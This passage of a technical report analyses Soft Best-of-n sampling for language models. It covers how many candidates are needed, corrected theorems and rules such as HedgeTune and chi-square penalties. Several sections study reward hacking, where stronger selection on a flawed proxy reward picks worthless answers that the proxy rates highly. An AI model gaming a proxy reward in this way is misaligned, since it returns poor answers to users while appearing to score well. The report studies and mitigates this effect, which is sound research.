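| 1,000,000 | 0.048 | 0.092 |
| 8.9 million (V) | 0.014 | 0.034 |

Soft Best-of-n is close to the best possible rule here, especially at small n. With 100 candidates, its distance is 0.78, and no other way of choosing among them could reduce that below 0.72.

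The threshold is gradual in this example because the standard deviation of log W is half its mean. A change of one standard deviation in log W changes the matching n by a factor of e^4, about 55. At n = e^KL, the output is still far from the target. The table nevertheless shows that V is a poor guide to how many candidates are needed. With 100,000 candidates, the distance is at most 0.21, but Theorem 1 of Verdun and colleagues, which depends on V, bounds the KL divergence only by 4.5 nats.

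Chatterjee and Diaconis make the same comparison for coin tosses. The reference distribution is 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the target is 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Here e^KL is about 3,700, while the variance-based sample size is about 2.8 million.

The required n is very sensitive to the temperature. With normal rewards, halving λ multiplies the KL divergence by four and so raises e^KL to the fourth power. In the example above, e^KL would go from 2,981 to about 8 × 10^13.

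### When log W is not concentrated

The KL divergence alone does not determine the number of candidates needed. Suppose one answer has probability 20% under the target and about 10^(−18) under the reference model, while all other answers keep their relative probabilities. The KL divergence is again about 8 nats, but log W is about 40 for that answer and slightly negative for the rest, so almost no answer has a log W near the average.

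A single draw from the reference model is already within 0.2 of this target in total variation. Reducing the distance to 0.1 takes at least 10^17 candidates, because the special answer has to appear among them. Any number in between, including e^8, barely reduces the distance.

Block and Polyanskiy use pairs of this form to prove their lower bound. If only the KL divergence is known, on the order of e^(KL/ε) candidates, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to come within ε of the target in total variation. In the worst case, at least ½e^(KL/(2ε)) are necessary. The sufficient number comes from a modified rejection sampler that ignores answers with very large density ratios and accepts the rest at the usual rate.

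If V is bounded instead, a number of candidates of order V/ε is enough, again up to logarithmic factors. Soft Best-of-n needs at most (1 + V)/ε candidates, by the total variation bound from the convergence section. Block and Polyanskiy's theorem implies that some targets require at least about V/(8ε) candidates under any rule. In the worst case over targets with a given V, the number of candidates Soft Best-of-n needs is therefore within a constant factor of the number the best possible rule needs.

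### Below the threshold, one candidate dominates

When n is well below e^KL, the candidate with the highest reward often has much of the total weight. In the example with normal rewards, if the n rewards are at their typical ranked positions, the probability of selecting this candidate is about 64% at n = 100, 37% at n = 2,981, 18% at n = 100,000 and 6% at n = 8.9 million.

With 100 candidates, Soft Best-of-n behaves much like Best-of-n. Its expected reward is about 2.3 standard deviations above the reference mean, compared with 2.5 for Best-of-n and 4 for the target. Lowering λ further would change the target greatly but could raise the expected reward by only 0.2 standard deviations.

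Chatterjee and Diaconis explain why this happens. Let a be the value of the density ratio W that one candidate in n exceeds on average, so that the largest W in a set is usually near a. When n is below the threshold, the target seldom returns answers with W at most a, and most such answers have W close to a. The expected total weight of the candidates with W at most a is then also of order a, so one candidate accounts for a non-vanishing share of the total.

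They prove a version of this for systems of growing size, such as longer and longer sequences of symbols. The average share of the largest weight shrinks exponentially with the size of the system above the threshold, but not at or below it. The theorem assumes that the average reward changes smoothly as the temperature moves from the reference distribution to the target. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) finds the same required sample size and also describes how the estimates behave below it.

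The same transition occurs in physics in the random energy model, which Bernard Derrida proposed as a simple model of disordered materials. *Contributions to Random Energy Models* (2007) describes the model as a system of 2^N states whose energies are independent normal variables with variance N. At temperature T, a state with energy E has weight e^(−E/T). If each candidate is a state and its reward is the negative of its energy, these are the weights of Soft Best-of-n with λ in place of T.

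When rewards are normal with standard deviation sλ, the two thresholds coincide. Most of the expected total weight comes from candidates with rewards about s standard deviations above the mean, which occur with probability roughly e^(−s²/2). If n is well below e^(s²/2), a set usually contains no such candidates, and its few best candidates account for most of its total weight. The KL divergence is s²/2, so this happens when n is well below e^KL.

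*Universality Classes for Extreme Value Statistics* shows that at low temperatures in the physical model, a finite number of states account for the statistical weight, even as the total number of states goes to infinity. *Kernel Density Estimators in Large Dimensions* (2024) calls the change to this behavior a condensation transition.

### Checking whether n is large enough

Users rarely know the KL divergence of the target, and with 100 candidates the entropy-based estimate D of Phan and colleagues cannot exceed 4.6 nats.

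Chatterjee and Diaconis propose a different check. They compute the largest selection probability in each set, average it over many sets, and treat n as large enough if the average is below a threshold such as 0.01. Elvira and Martino mention the reciprocal of the largest probability as an alternative to the effective sample size. In the coin example, Chatterjee and Diaconis averaged over 500 sets at each n, up to a million draws. The average largest probability was stable and correctly showed that small samples were not enough. The usual standard error estimate stayed fairly small throughout, which was misleading.

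They also prove that a convergence test based on the estimated variance is flawed in principle. For any tolerance, the test will very probably report convergence by some sample size that depends only on the tolerance, not on the target. The sample size in the proof is far too large to serve as a practical estimate.

Like D and the effective sample size, the largest selection probability can look acceptable when the good answers were never drawn. Chatterjee and Diaconis give the example of a uniform reference distribution on N points and a target that puts about half its probability on one of them. If that point is never drawn, the check can pass even though n is much smaller than N.

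### Long answers and whole-sequence selection

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* examines the effect of answer length with a simplified model. An answer consists of m symbols, drawn independently from the same distribution. Each symbol has a reward between 0 and 1, with expected value μ, and the reward of the answer is the average of its symbols' rewards.

The average reward of a long sequence is nearly always close to μ. By Hoeffding's inequality, a single sequence exceeds μ by at least g with probability at most e^(−2mg²). The best of n sequences therefore does so with probability at most ne^(−2mg²). Proposition 1 of the paper expresses this limit in terms of the gain that n candidates can reach:

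Pr( reward of Best-of-n ≥ μ + √(α log n/(2m)) ) ≤ 1 − (1 − n^(−α))^n

For any α above 1, the right-hand side goes to zero as n grows, so the gain is at most about √(log n/(2m)).

With m = 1,000 symbols and a gain of 0.1, the exponent 2mg² is 20, and a good chance of success requires about e^20 (485 million) candidates. Hoeffding's inequality understates the number in some cases. For example, if each symbol has reward 0 or 1 with equal probability, a sequence has an average reward of at least 0.6 about once in 7 billion draws. Soft Best-of-n cannot do better, because it selects from the same sequences.

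Selecting each symbol separately needs far fewer draws. If the symbol rewards are 0 or 1 and the method keeps the best of n options for each position, the expected reward per symbol is 1 − (1 − μ)^n. With μ = 0.5, two options raise it to 0.75, and the average over 1,000 symbols will be close to that value. This takes 2,000 symbol draws, as many as in two complete sequences.

The comparison also holds for the tilted target. Because the total reward is a sum, the target for whole sequences factorises:

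e^(r(x_1, …, x_m)/λ) = e^(r(x_1)/(mλ)) × … × e^(r(x_m)/(mλ))

Tilting each symbol independently at temperature λ′ = mλ therefore produces the same target as tilting the whole sequence at λ, but the two methods need different numbers of draws to approximate it.

For example, consider a sequence of 100 symbols, each with the two options from the running example (density ratios 1.5 and 0.5). The KL divergence of the whole-sequence target is 13.1 nats, so e^KL is about 480,000. With 1,000 complete sequences, every selection rule stays at least 0.85 away from the target in total variation, by the factor-n limit. If Soft Best-of-n is instead applied to each symbol with 100 options per position, it generates as many symbols as 100 complete sequences contain, and the KL divergence from the target is about 0.001 nats. The errors of the symbols add up, so the number of options per position must grow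 with the sequence length, but only in proportion to its square root.

### Correcting the bound for sequences

Theorem 4 of the paper extends the O(1/n) bound to whole sequences. Let v be the chi-square divergence for one symbol at temperature mλ. The printed bound is

KL(P* ‖ P_n) ≤ log(1 + v^m/n)

The exponent is in the wrong place. The density ratio of a sequence is the product of the ratios of its symbols, and these are independent under P. The mean of its square is therefore (1 + v)^m, and the chi-square divergence of the whole sequence is

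V = (1 + v)^m − 1

Appendix H of the paper derives this expression and then replaces it with v^m, which is correct only for m = 1. This objection, like the one to the paper's lower bound on total variation, comes from checking the algebra, not from a published correction.

The printed bound fails in the two-answer example, where v = 0.25. With two symbols and n = 1, the output is a draw from the reference model, and its true KL divergence is 2 × 0.131 = 0.262 nats. The printed bound is log 1.0625, or 0.061, which is below the true divergence. The corrected bound is log 1.5625, or 0.446. Whenever v is below 1, the printed bound falls as the sequence gets longer, even though the target becomes harder to reach.

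If the symbol rewards lie between 0 and 1, v is at most sinh²(1/(2λ′)), by the same argument as for single answers. Since 1 + sinh² = cosh² (the squared hyperbolic cosine), the corrected form is

KL(P* ‖ P_n) ≤ log( 1 + (cosh^(2m)(1/(2λ′)) − 1)/n )

Verdun and colleagues also derive a sufficient number of candidates for a KL divergence of at most ε:

n ≥ (1/ε) · ( (e^(2/λ′) − 1)/4 )^m

For temperatures λ′ up to about 1.13, this number is larger than the corrected bound requires, so the condition remains valid. At higher temperatures it can fail. For example, with λ′ = 2, ten symbols and ε = 0.01, a single candidate satisfies the condition, but the actual divergence is 0.30 nats if each symbol's reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

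The paper's main conclusion still holds after the correction. For any fixed λ′ and any reward that varies, 1 + v is above 1, so the bound on the required n grows exponentially with m. The factor-n limit implies that this growth is unavoidable, which does not follow from the paper's lower bound. The KL divergence of the sequence is m times that of one symbol, while the fluctuations of log W grow only like √m. The condition of Chatterjee and Diaconis therefore holds for long sequences, and every selection rule needs about e^KL candidates, to leading order in the exponent.

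### How real text differs

Verdun and colleagues stress that a language model's tokens are not independent and that the reward is almost certainly not a sum over tokens. Either fact can change how the number of candidates needed, n, depends on sequence length.

In real text, an early choice, such as whether the first sentence takes a correct approach, can affect an answer's reward more than hundreds of later tokens. Rewards can therefore vary widely between complete answers, even long ones.

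If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and the model answers correctly with probability p, then V is at most (1 − p)/p at any temperature. For p = 0.2 this bound is 4, so Theorem 1 guarantees a KL divergence of at most 0.01 nats with 400 candidates. Length affects the bound only through p. If a solution needs 20 independent steps that each succeed 90% of the time, p is about 0.12, but with 100 such steps it is about 0.00003.

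In the additive model, the number of candidates needed grows exponentially with answer length if the target must achieve a fixed gain per symbol. If λ stays fixed instead, the temperature per symbol, mλ, rises with length and the target moves closer to the reference model. For example, with λ = 0.1 and 1,000 symbols that each have reward 0 or 1 with equal probability, V is only 0.025. A few candidates are then enough, but the target's expected reward is only 0.5025, compared with 0.5 under the reference model.

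Selecting token by token is also harder with real text than in the theoretical model, because a token's value depends on what comes after it. Even a suitable reward must be evaluated at every step, and Verdun and colleagues note that this can require a prohibitive amount of computation. They suggest intermediate designs, such as selecting blocks whose length changes during generation. One could also treat each step in a chain of reasoning as a symbol, if a reward model can score individual steps.

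### The cost of a larger n

If each answer has 500 tokens, selecting one from 1,000 candidates requires generating 500,000 tokens and evaluating the reward 1,000 times. Because the candidates are independent, several processors can generate them at the same time, which shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation. Verdun and colleagues leave an analysis of these computing requirements in real systems to future work.

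The gains diminish as n grows. With normally distributed rewards, the best of n candidates scores on average the following number of standard deviations above the mean:

| n | Expected highest reward |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |

Soft Best-of-n cannot exceed these Best-of-n values at any temperature. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 takes a hundred times as much compute and raises the Best-of-n reward by at most 1.34 standard deviations. That gain is in the measured reward, which may differ from the true reward.

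The e^KL threshold also indicates which temperatures are worth using with a given budget. If rewards are roughly normal with standard deviation σ, the KL divergence is σ²/(2λ²), and n reaches e^KL when

λ = σ/√(2 log n)

For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, the threshold temperature is about σ/√(2 ln n), which is 0.33σ for 100 candidates, 0.27σ for 1,000 and 0.23σ for 10,000. The output distribution can come close to the reward-tilted distribution when λ is well above this threshold. If λ is well below it, the best few candidates get most of the selection probability, and the result depends more on n than on λ.

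## What more candidates do when the reward is imperfect

The convergence results so far concern the reward used for selection, r(x), which in practice is usually a proxy, meaning a learned approximation of the true reward t(x). As n grows, Soft Best-of-n converges to the target distribution tilted by r, and its expected true reward converges to the average of t under that distribution. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total variation bound limits the remaining difference to (1 + V)/n. More candidates reduce this sampling error but not the gap between r and t.

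Selecting harder on r can even lower t, an effect called overoptimization or reward hacking. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value. Likewise, the candidate with the highest proxy score is often one whose score is too high.

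### A three-answer example

Suppose a prompt has three kinds of answer:

| Answer | Probability under P | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.899 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Flawed | 0.001 | 1 | 0 |

The proxy is nearly right about 99.9% of the model's output, but it gives its top score to a rare answer that is worthless. The expected true reward is:

| n | Best-of-n | Soft Best-of-n, λ = 0.1 | Soft Best-of-n, λ = 0.02 |
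|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| 10 | 0.818 | 0.785 | 0.818 |
| 50 | 0.949 | 0.900 | 0.950 |
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.911 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 0.908 | 0.576 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.908 | 0.403 |

The true reward of Best-of-n rises until n = 38, where it reaches 0.954. By then nearly every set contains a good answer, and few contain a flawed one. With 1,000 candidates, 63% of sets contain a flawed answer, and Best-of-n returns a flawed answer whenever the set contains one. At λ = 0.1, the reward-tilted distribution gives the flawed answer a probability of 2.3%, so the true reward of Soft Best-of-n levels off at 0.908.

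This protection depends on the temperature. The true reward of the target, which Soft Best-of-n approaches for large n, varies with λ as follows:

| λ | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.598 | 0.720 | 0.908 | 0.948 | 0.930 | 0.403 | 0.005 |

At λ = 0.5, Soft Best-of-n never reaches the 0.634 that Best-of-n earns with three candidates, however many candidates it uses. At λ = 0.01 and n = 1,000, Soft Best-of-n earns 0.370, about the same as Best-of-n. Even with the best λ, the reward it approaches as n grows without bound is slightly lower than what Best-of-n earns with 38 candidates. The advantage of a well-chosen λ is that generating too many candidates wastes only computing time.

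The earlier result that expected reward lies between its values under P and under the target holds only for the proxy reward. At λ = 0.02, the true reward falls below the reference model's 0.550 with enough candidates.

### Coverage limits the damage

How much harm can a proxy with a small average error do? Let e² be its mean squared error under the reference model, E_P[(r − t)²]. For any output distribution Q, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

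E_Q|r − t| = Σ P(x) · (Q(x)/P(x)) · |r(x) − t(x)| ≤ √( C(Q) · e² )

where C(Q) = Σ Q(x)²/P(x) is the coverage of Q, or 1 plus its chi-square divergence from P. A distribution that stays close to P can't put much weight on the proxy's rare mistakes.

In the example, e² is 0.002 and the target at λ = 0.1 has coverage 7.58, so the target's average error is at most 0.123. Its actual average error is 0.107. The bound of 0.123 also holds for Soft Best-of-n at every n, because the chi-square divergence of P_n from P never exceeds V.

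Best-of-n has no such fixed limit. It can raise an answer's probability up to n-fold, so its coverage is at most n and the bound becomes √(n e²), which grows with n. The actual error can grow at the same rate. Suppose an answer has probability 1/n and the proxy overrates it by e√n, enough to rank it first, while scoring everything else correctly. The mean squared error is then e², and Best-of-n returns the overrated answer 63% of the time, for an average error of 0.63e√n.

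Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, build a general theory on these two quantities. They measure regret, the amount by which a method's expected true reward falls short of that of some better comparison distribution. Their lower bound covers every method that draws candidates and sees their proxy rewards and probabilities. For any such method and any coverage level C from 16 up to the largest possible, some pair of true and proxy rewards with mean squared error e² gives a regret of at least

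¼ √( C e² )

against a comparison distribution with coverage at most C. With C = 100 and e² = 0.002, this is 0.11. No amount of computation can remove it, because the information in the proxy runs out.

Huang and colleagues prove that Best-of-n can match this limit, with a well-chosen n, if the comparison distribution's density ratio has a suitable maximum. It cannot in general if only the average ratio C is known. A rough calculation shows why. With n candidates, Best-of-n may miss answers whose density ratio is above n, and these have a total probability of up to C/n under the comparison distribution. A larger n reduces that loss but increases the error term √(n e²). Performance gets worse beyond the n that best balances the two, and even at that n the regret is of order (C e²)^(1/3) rather than (C e²)^(1/2). When C e² is 0.001, those values are 0.1 and 0.03.

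### Regret bounds for Soft Best-of-n

Aminian and colleagues extend the analysis to Soft Best-of-n. They first calibrate both rewards, replacing each score by the probability that the answer beats a random draw from the reference model, with ties counting half. Rewards then lie between 0 and 1 and are spread evenly under P if ties are rare. Their measure of the proxy's error depends on the temperature:

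ε_λ = λ log E_P[ e^((r − t)²/λ) ]

As λ approaches infinity, this tilted error approaches the mean squared error. As λ approaches zero, it approaches the largest squared error on any answer, ε_0, so rare mistakes matter a great deal at low temperatures. In the three-answer example, the mean squared error is 0.002, but ε_λ is 0.314 at λ = 0.1 and ε_0 is 1.

Let C_r be 1 divided by the probability that P produces a top-scoring answer under the proxy, and let C_t be the same quantity for the true reward. If both rewards reach a maximum of 1, the regret of Soft Best-of-n against always returning a truly best answer is at most

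√ε_λ (√C_r + √C_t) + 2√( ½ log(1 + (C_r − 1)/n) ) + λ log C_t

Only the middle term depends on n, and it vanishes as n grows. The last term is the price of smoothing, since a positive temperature leaves some probability on answers that are not the best. For Best-of-n that term disappears, but ε_0 takes the place of ε_λ. With very many candidates, the Soft Best-of-n bound is therefore no larger than the Best-of-n bound when

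λ log C_t ≤ (√ε_0 − √ε_λ)(√C_r + √C_t)

Smoothing improves the bound when the proxy's worst error is much larger than its tilted error and the chosen temperature is not too high. With an accurate proxy, both errors are zero and Best-of-n has the smaller bound.

The paper's upper bounds on regret are too large to be of practical use. In one of its numerical examples, the best answers have probability 0.05, the proxy mislabels 5% of answers, and n is 256. The bounds are 9.3 for Best-of-n and 5.2 for Soft Best-of-n at its best temperature of about 0.53, but regret in this setting cannot exceed 1. The lower bound for Best-of-n is similarly weak because it subtracts the smaller of 1 and n√ε_0, which makes it negative unless the proxy is almost exact.

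The comparison itself also has a problem, found by checking the proof rather than in a published correction. The proof first bounds each error term using the mean squared error e², then replaces e² with the larger ε_λ. Keeping e² gives a smaller bound that holds at every temperature, including the Best-of-n limit. The two methods then have the same error term, but Soft Best-of-n has the extra λ log C_t, so the comparison no longer favours smoothing.

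What smoothing does reduce is coverage. The proof also replaces the coverage of each tilted target with its maximum over all temperatures. Keeping the values at the actual λ, and keeping a divergence term that the theorem drops, gives for large n

regret ≤ e(√C_λ,r + √C_λ,t) + λ( log C_t − KL(P* ‖ P) )

where C_λ,r and C_λ,t are the coverages of the targets tilted by the proxy and by the true reward, and P* is the proxy's target. For the three-answer example at λ = 0.1, this version gives 0.33 and the actual regret is 0.092. The published formulas give 19.7 for Soft Best-of-n and 34.8 for Best-of-n.

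### Experiments with strong and weak proxies

Aminian and colleagues tested the method on Olmo-2 1B, a small open language model, using prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. They generated up to 256 answers per prompt and selected among them with either a strong reward model, ArmoRM 8B, or a weaker one, Beaver 7B. They used GPT-4o's ratings of how harmless the selected answers were as the true reward.

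With the weak reward model, Best-of-n got worse at large n, and suitable values of λ reduced the decline. A third reward model, of intermediate quality, showed the same pattern. The effect was modest. With the weakest model, the normalised harmlessness scores all lay between roughly 0.48 and 0.52, compared with about 0.5 to 0.85 with the strong one. The researchers tried a grid of λ values and left a rule for choosing one to future work, so the results show that a helpful λ existed but don't show that a user would have found it. The judge's instructions, as printed in the appendix, define scores of 0, 1 and 2 but call for an answer of 1, 2 or 3.

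### When true reward must fall

Khalaf and colleagues ask when Best-of-n must eventually overoptimize. They write the true reward as a function t(u) of an answer's proxy rank u, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. With the rank density n u^(n−1) from the Best-of-n divergence formula, and negligible ties, the expected true reward is

f(n) = ∫ t(u) · n u^(n−1) du

They claim that f has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward. Four patterns are then possible, depending on whether t rises or falls with u at each end of the ranking:

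| True reward at the lowest ranks | True reward at the highest ranks | Effect of increasing n |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Steady improvement |
| Rises | Falls | Improvement, then decline |
| Falls | Rises | Decline, then improvement |
| Falls | Falls | Steady decline |

The "inevitability" in the theorem's title therefore applies only to proxies that give higher scores to the better answers among poor ones but to the worse answers among the top-ranked ones.

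The claim is too general as stated. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers between the 30th and 90th percentiles by proxy rank and for those above the 99.9th, and 0 for all others. The expected true reward of Best-of-n is then 0.9^n − 0.3^n + 1 − 0.999^n. It has two turning points, rising from 0.601 at n = 1 to 0.722 at n = 2, falling to 0.053 near n = 45, and then climbing back towards 1. The proof applies a theorem about sign changes to a function that changes with n, but the theorem only covers a fixed function. This counterexample is also original to this report.

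If the true reward rises with proxy rank up to some point and then falls, f does have at most one peak. The three-answer example meets this condition, and its peak is at n = 38. Khalaf and colleagues note that their guarantee does not extend to Soft Best-of-n.

### HedgeTune

HedgeTune looks for the setting at which stronger selection on the proxy stops raising the true reward. It needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores, but no access to the model's probabilities. The true scores might come from a stronger reward model that is too expensive for everyday use, or from a language model acting as a judge. After this one-time calibration, the method uses only the proxy.

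The algorithm converts the proxy scores to ranks and solves an equation for the point where the derivative of the expected true reward is zero. For Best-of-n the equation is

∫ t(u) (1 + n log u) u^(n−1) du = 0

and the solution is rounded to a whole number. For Soft Best-of-n, the user fixes n and the algorithm solves for λ. A short calculation gives the derivative. Raising 1/λ changes each selection probability q_i at the rate q_i(u_i − ū), where ū is the average rank in the set under those probabilities. The derivative of the expected true reward is therefore the average, over many sets, of the covariance between t and u within a set. As long as higher-ranked candidates tend to be truly better, lowering λ helps. At the solution, the average covariance is zero.

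A zero derivative can also mark a minimum, and there may be more than one solution if the true reward has several peaks. Since the user has true scores, it is safer to estimate the expected true reward over a grid of settings and choose the best one. The sample must also include answers that the proxy scores wrongly. In the three-answer example, 1,000 scored answers include no flawed one 37% of the time, and a larger n would then always look better in the data.

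Khalaf and colleagues tested the idea in two settings. In the synthetic one, they generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and altered the proxy so that it ranked the top answers in reverse order of quality, varying the altered share from 5% to 20%. They measured true reward as the probability of beating a random answer by at least 10%. Even with 5% altered, Soft Best-of-n with a tuned λ gained about 10% in true reward from roughly n = 50, compared with Best-of-n at the same n rather than at its own best n.

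The more realistic test used 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. An established reward model, AlpacaRM, supplied the true reward. The researchers trained much smaller proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 of its preference labels, flipping 25% of the labels in some runs. Where overoptimization appeared, tuning n in Best-of-n or λ in Soft Best-of-n avoided the decline in true reward. Where the proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best choice was to sample from the reference model without selection. The researchers also tuned a variant that draws a random number of candidates.

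### Penalising the chi-square divergence

Huang and colleagues change the selection rule instead of tuning n. Since the proxy's error under Q is at most √(C(Q) e²), a penalty on C(Q) guards directly against the worst case. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, approximates the distribution that maximises expected proxy reward minus a multiple of the chi-square divergence from P. Writing that multiple as γ/2 and setting the derivative to zero gives

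Q(x) = P(x) · max( r(x) − τ, 0 ) / γ

with the threshold τ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Answers scoring below τ get no probability. Above it, the density ratio rises linearly with the reward, whereas in the tilted target it rises exponentially. A small proxy advantage therefore can't turn into a huge advantage in selection, except when γ is so small that τ is close to the top score.

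In the three-answer example, γ = 0.04 puts the threshold at about 0.5. Ordinary answers drop out, the flawed answer gets a probability of 1.2%, and the true reward is 0.988. Tuning γ also requires less precision than tuning λ for the tilted target. The true reward stays above 0.9 for γ from about 0.0011 to 0.05, while the tilted target achieves this only for λ from about 0.042 to 0.104.

The algorithm estimates the threshold from the candidates and then applies rejection sampling. Huang and colleagues prove that with the right γ it reaches the best possible regret in their framework, and that extra candidates do not cause overoptimization beyond a point set by γ. For several language models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of Best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the accuracy of their method did not fall.

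Aminian and colleagues ran InferenceTimePessimism in their harmlessness experiment and found it comparable to Soft Best-of-n. They prefer Soft Best-of-n because it is easier to implement, with one parameter besides n and no threshold to estimate. They also object that the regret guarantee for InferenceTimePessimism leaves out the error in estimating the threshold.

### Is Best-of-n really suboptimal?

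Sriraman and Block (2026) revisited the conclusion of that work, which Block had co-authored a year earlier, in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They point out that a well-tuned Best-of-n mostly did better than the chi-square method in the earlier experiments, and they attribute the mismatch between theory and practice to the choice of measures. Reward models usually learn from comparisons between pairs of answers, so the numerical size of a true reward may mean little. Multiplying a proxy reward by 10 also changes its squared error without changing which answer Best-of-n selects.

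This analysis replaces expected reward with the win rate, the probability that the returned answer is truly better than a random draw from the reference model. It also replaces squared error with the pairwise error ε, essentially the probability that the proxy and the true reward rank two random answers differently. In the three-answer example, ε is 0.002 because the proxy ranks a pair wrongly only when exactly one answer is flawed.

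Let W_c be the density ratio of a comparison distribution to P, and let E(M) be the average of max(W_c − M, 0) under P, which is the part of that distribution beyond an M-fold increase. Up to a constant factor, the win rate of Best-of-n falls short of the comparison's by at most

n ε log(1/ε) + E( n / log(1/ε) )

The n ε term follows from the n-fold limit, which also limits how often proxy mistakes occur. The other term measures what the candidates fail to cover. A matching lower bound shows that every method has worst-case regret of at least order M ε + E(M), for the best M. Best-of-n with a tuned n is therefore optimal for win rate up to a logarithmic factor.

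It still overoptimizes when n is too large. As a remedy, Sriraman and Block pick uniformly from the best n/M candidates instead of always taking the first. The regret is then at most of order

E(M) + M ε + 1/n

and no longer grows with n. As n increases, the output approaches the reference distribution restricted to the top 1/M of answers by proxy score. With M = 10 in the three-answer example, the true reward approaches 0.990. At n = 1,000 it is about 0.97, because some sets have too few good answers to fill the top tenth. This also contradicts a side remark in the paper, which puts the total variation distance from the limit at no more than 1/n. The distance here is about 0.03. The regret bound does not depend on the remark.

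The example gives these values for each rule at its best setting:

| Rule | Best setting | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tilted target (Soft Best-of-n, large n) | λ = 0.067 | 0.948 |
| Best-of-n | n = 38 | 0.954 |
| Chi-square penalty, large n | γ = 0.04 | 0.988 |
| Uniform choice from the top 1/M, large n | M = 9.9 | 0.990 |

This ranking does not always hold. The top-tenth rule does well here because flawed answers make up only 1% of the top tenth and good answers happen to fill the rest. For win rate, Sriraman and Block prove that the chi-square method can be worse than theirs by any constant factor. For expected reward, they show that a small pairwise error guarantees nothing, since a proxy can order almost every pair correctly and still miss a rare, very valuable answer.

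The two theories therefore do not contradict each other. Win rate is the natural measure when people can say which of two answers is better but not by how much. It is less suitable when a few answers could do serious harm, because a dangerous answer counts as one lost comparison, the same as a slightly dull one. The earlier warning about Best-of-n at large n matters more then. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, the two measures agree up to a constant, and a tuned Best-of-n is optimal under both theories.

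### The tails of the proxy's error

These results don't imply that a large n is always harmful. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus an independent error, and both are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected true reward of a response is then half its proxy score. As n grows, the expected true reward of Best-of-n rises half as much as the proxy reward but never falls, so there is no overoptimization. It is 1.77 at n = 100 and 2.72 at n = 10,000.

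The result reverses if large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution, while very high true rewards remain rare. An extreme proxy score then almost always comes from an extreme error. Since the error is independent of quality, the true reward of the selected answer falls back towards the reference model's average as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso that training with a KL penalty can fail in the same way. Soft Best-of-n has a further problem when the proxy is heavy-tailed and unbounded, because e^(r/λ) then has an infinite mean and the tilted target doesn't exist.

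Calibrating the proxy limits the effect of extreme scores. When scores are ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1, the largest density ratio at temperature λ is about 1/λ. At λ = 0.1, answers that make up 0.1% of the model's output can therefore make up at most about 1% of the target distribution, however high their raw scores. Ties weaken this limit in the three-answer example, but calibration still raises the target's true reward from 0.908 to 0.956 at λ = 0.1, and from 0.403 to 0.889 at λ = 0.02. Calibration cannot correct the order of the answers, so at λ = 0.01 the flawed answer still dominates and the true reward is only 0.39.

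## Ways to approach the target with fewer full candidates

Soft Best-of-n generates n complete answers from the reference model and returns one. Variants can use a smaller model to generate the candidates, drop weak candidates before they are complete, carry a selected answer into another round, or let the number of draws vary. All of these methods select with the same reward, so errors in the reward affect each one.

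### Candidates from a smaller model

Guided speculative inference, the method of Geuter and colleagues, lets a small draft model S write the candidates. Selecting among them by reward alone would lead to S tilted by the reward, which is the wrong target. A correction to the reward fixes this. Since P(x) = S(x) · P(x)/S(x),

P(x) e^(r(x)/λ) = S(x) e^(r_S(x)/λ), where r_S(x) = r(x) + λ log( P(x)/S(x) )

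Tilting S by the corrected reward r_S gives the same distribution as tilting P by r, so Soft Best-of-n with candidates from S and rewards r_S converges to the tilted target P*.

In the two-answer example, P gives a and b equal probability and e^(1/λ) = 3. If the draft model gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the weights e^(r_S/λ) are 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 for a and 0.625 for b. Multiplying these weights by the draft probabilities gives 1.5 and 0.5, which normalize to the target's 0.75 and 0.25. Without the correction, the probability of a would approach 0.43.

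The large model still has to compute P(x) for every candidate. It can do this in one pass over the finished text, whereas generating the same text takes one pass per token.

The convergence theorem carries over with S in place of P. If V_S is the chi-square divergence of the target from S, then KL(P* ‖ output) ≤ log(1 + V_S/n). In the example, V_S is 1.89 while V is 0.25, so the same bound takes 7.6 times as many candidates. Geuter and colleagues split V_S into a part for the draft model and a part for the reward. For rewards between 0 and R, they guarantee a divergence of at most ε when

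n ≥ ( (1 + χ²(P ‖ S)) e^(2R/λ) − 1 ) / (e^ε − 1)

Here χ²(P ‖ S) is the chi-square divergence of the large model from the draft model. The theorem also has a coverage condition, which requires P(x)/S(x) to be bounded above. Reweighting cannot recover an answer that the draft model never generates.

With χ² = 2, R = 1 and λ = 1, reaching a divergence of 0.1 nats takes 201 candidates. The experiments used λ = 0.05, for which the formula gives about 7 × 10^18 candidates. The formula covers the worst case, so the true requirement may be far smaller, but the theorem cannot explain results obtained with 256 candidates or fewer.

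### One reasoning step at a time

The method works on reasoning steps, which end at a blank line, instead of whole answers. At each step it does the following:

1. The draft model writes n possible next steps.
2. A process reward model, which scores partial answers, rates each one, and the method adds the correction λ log(P/S) for that step.
3. Softmax selection picks one. If its corrected reward is at least a threshold u, the method keeps it.
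4. Otherwise the large model writes n steps of its own, and Soft Best-of-n selects among them with the uncorrected reward.

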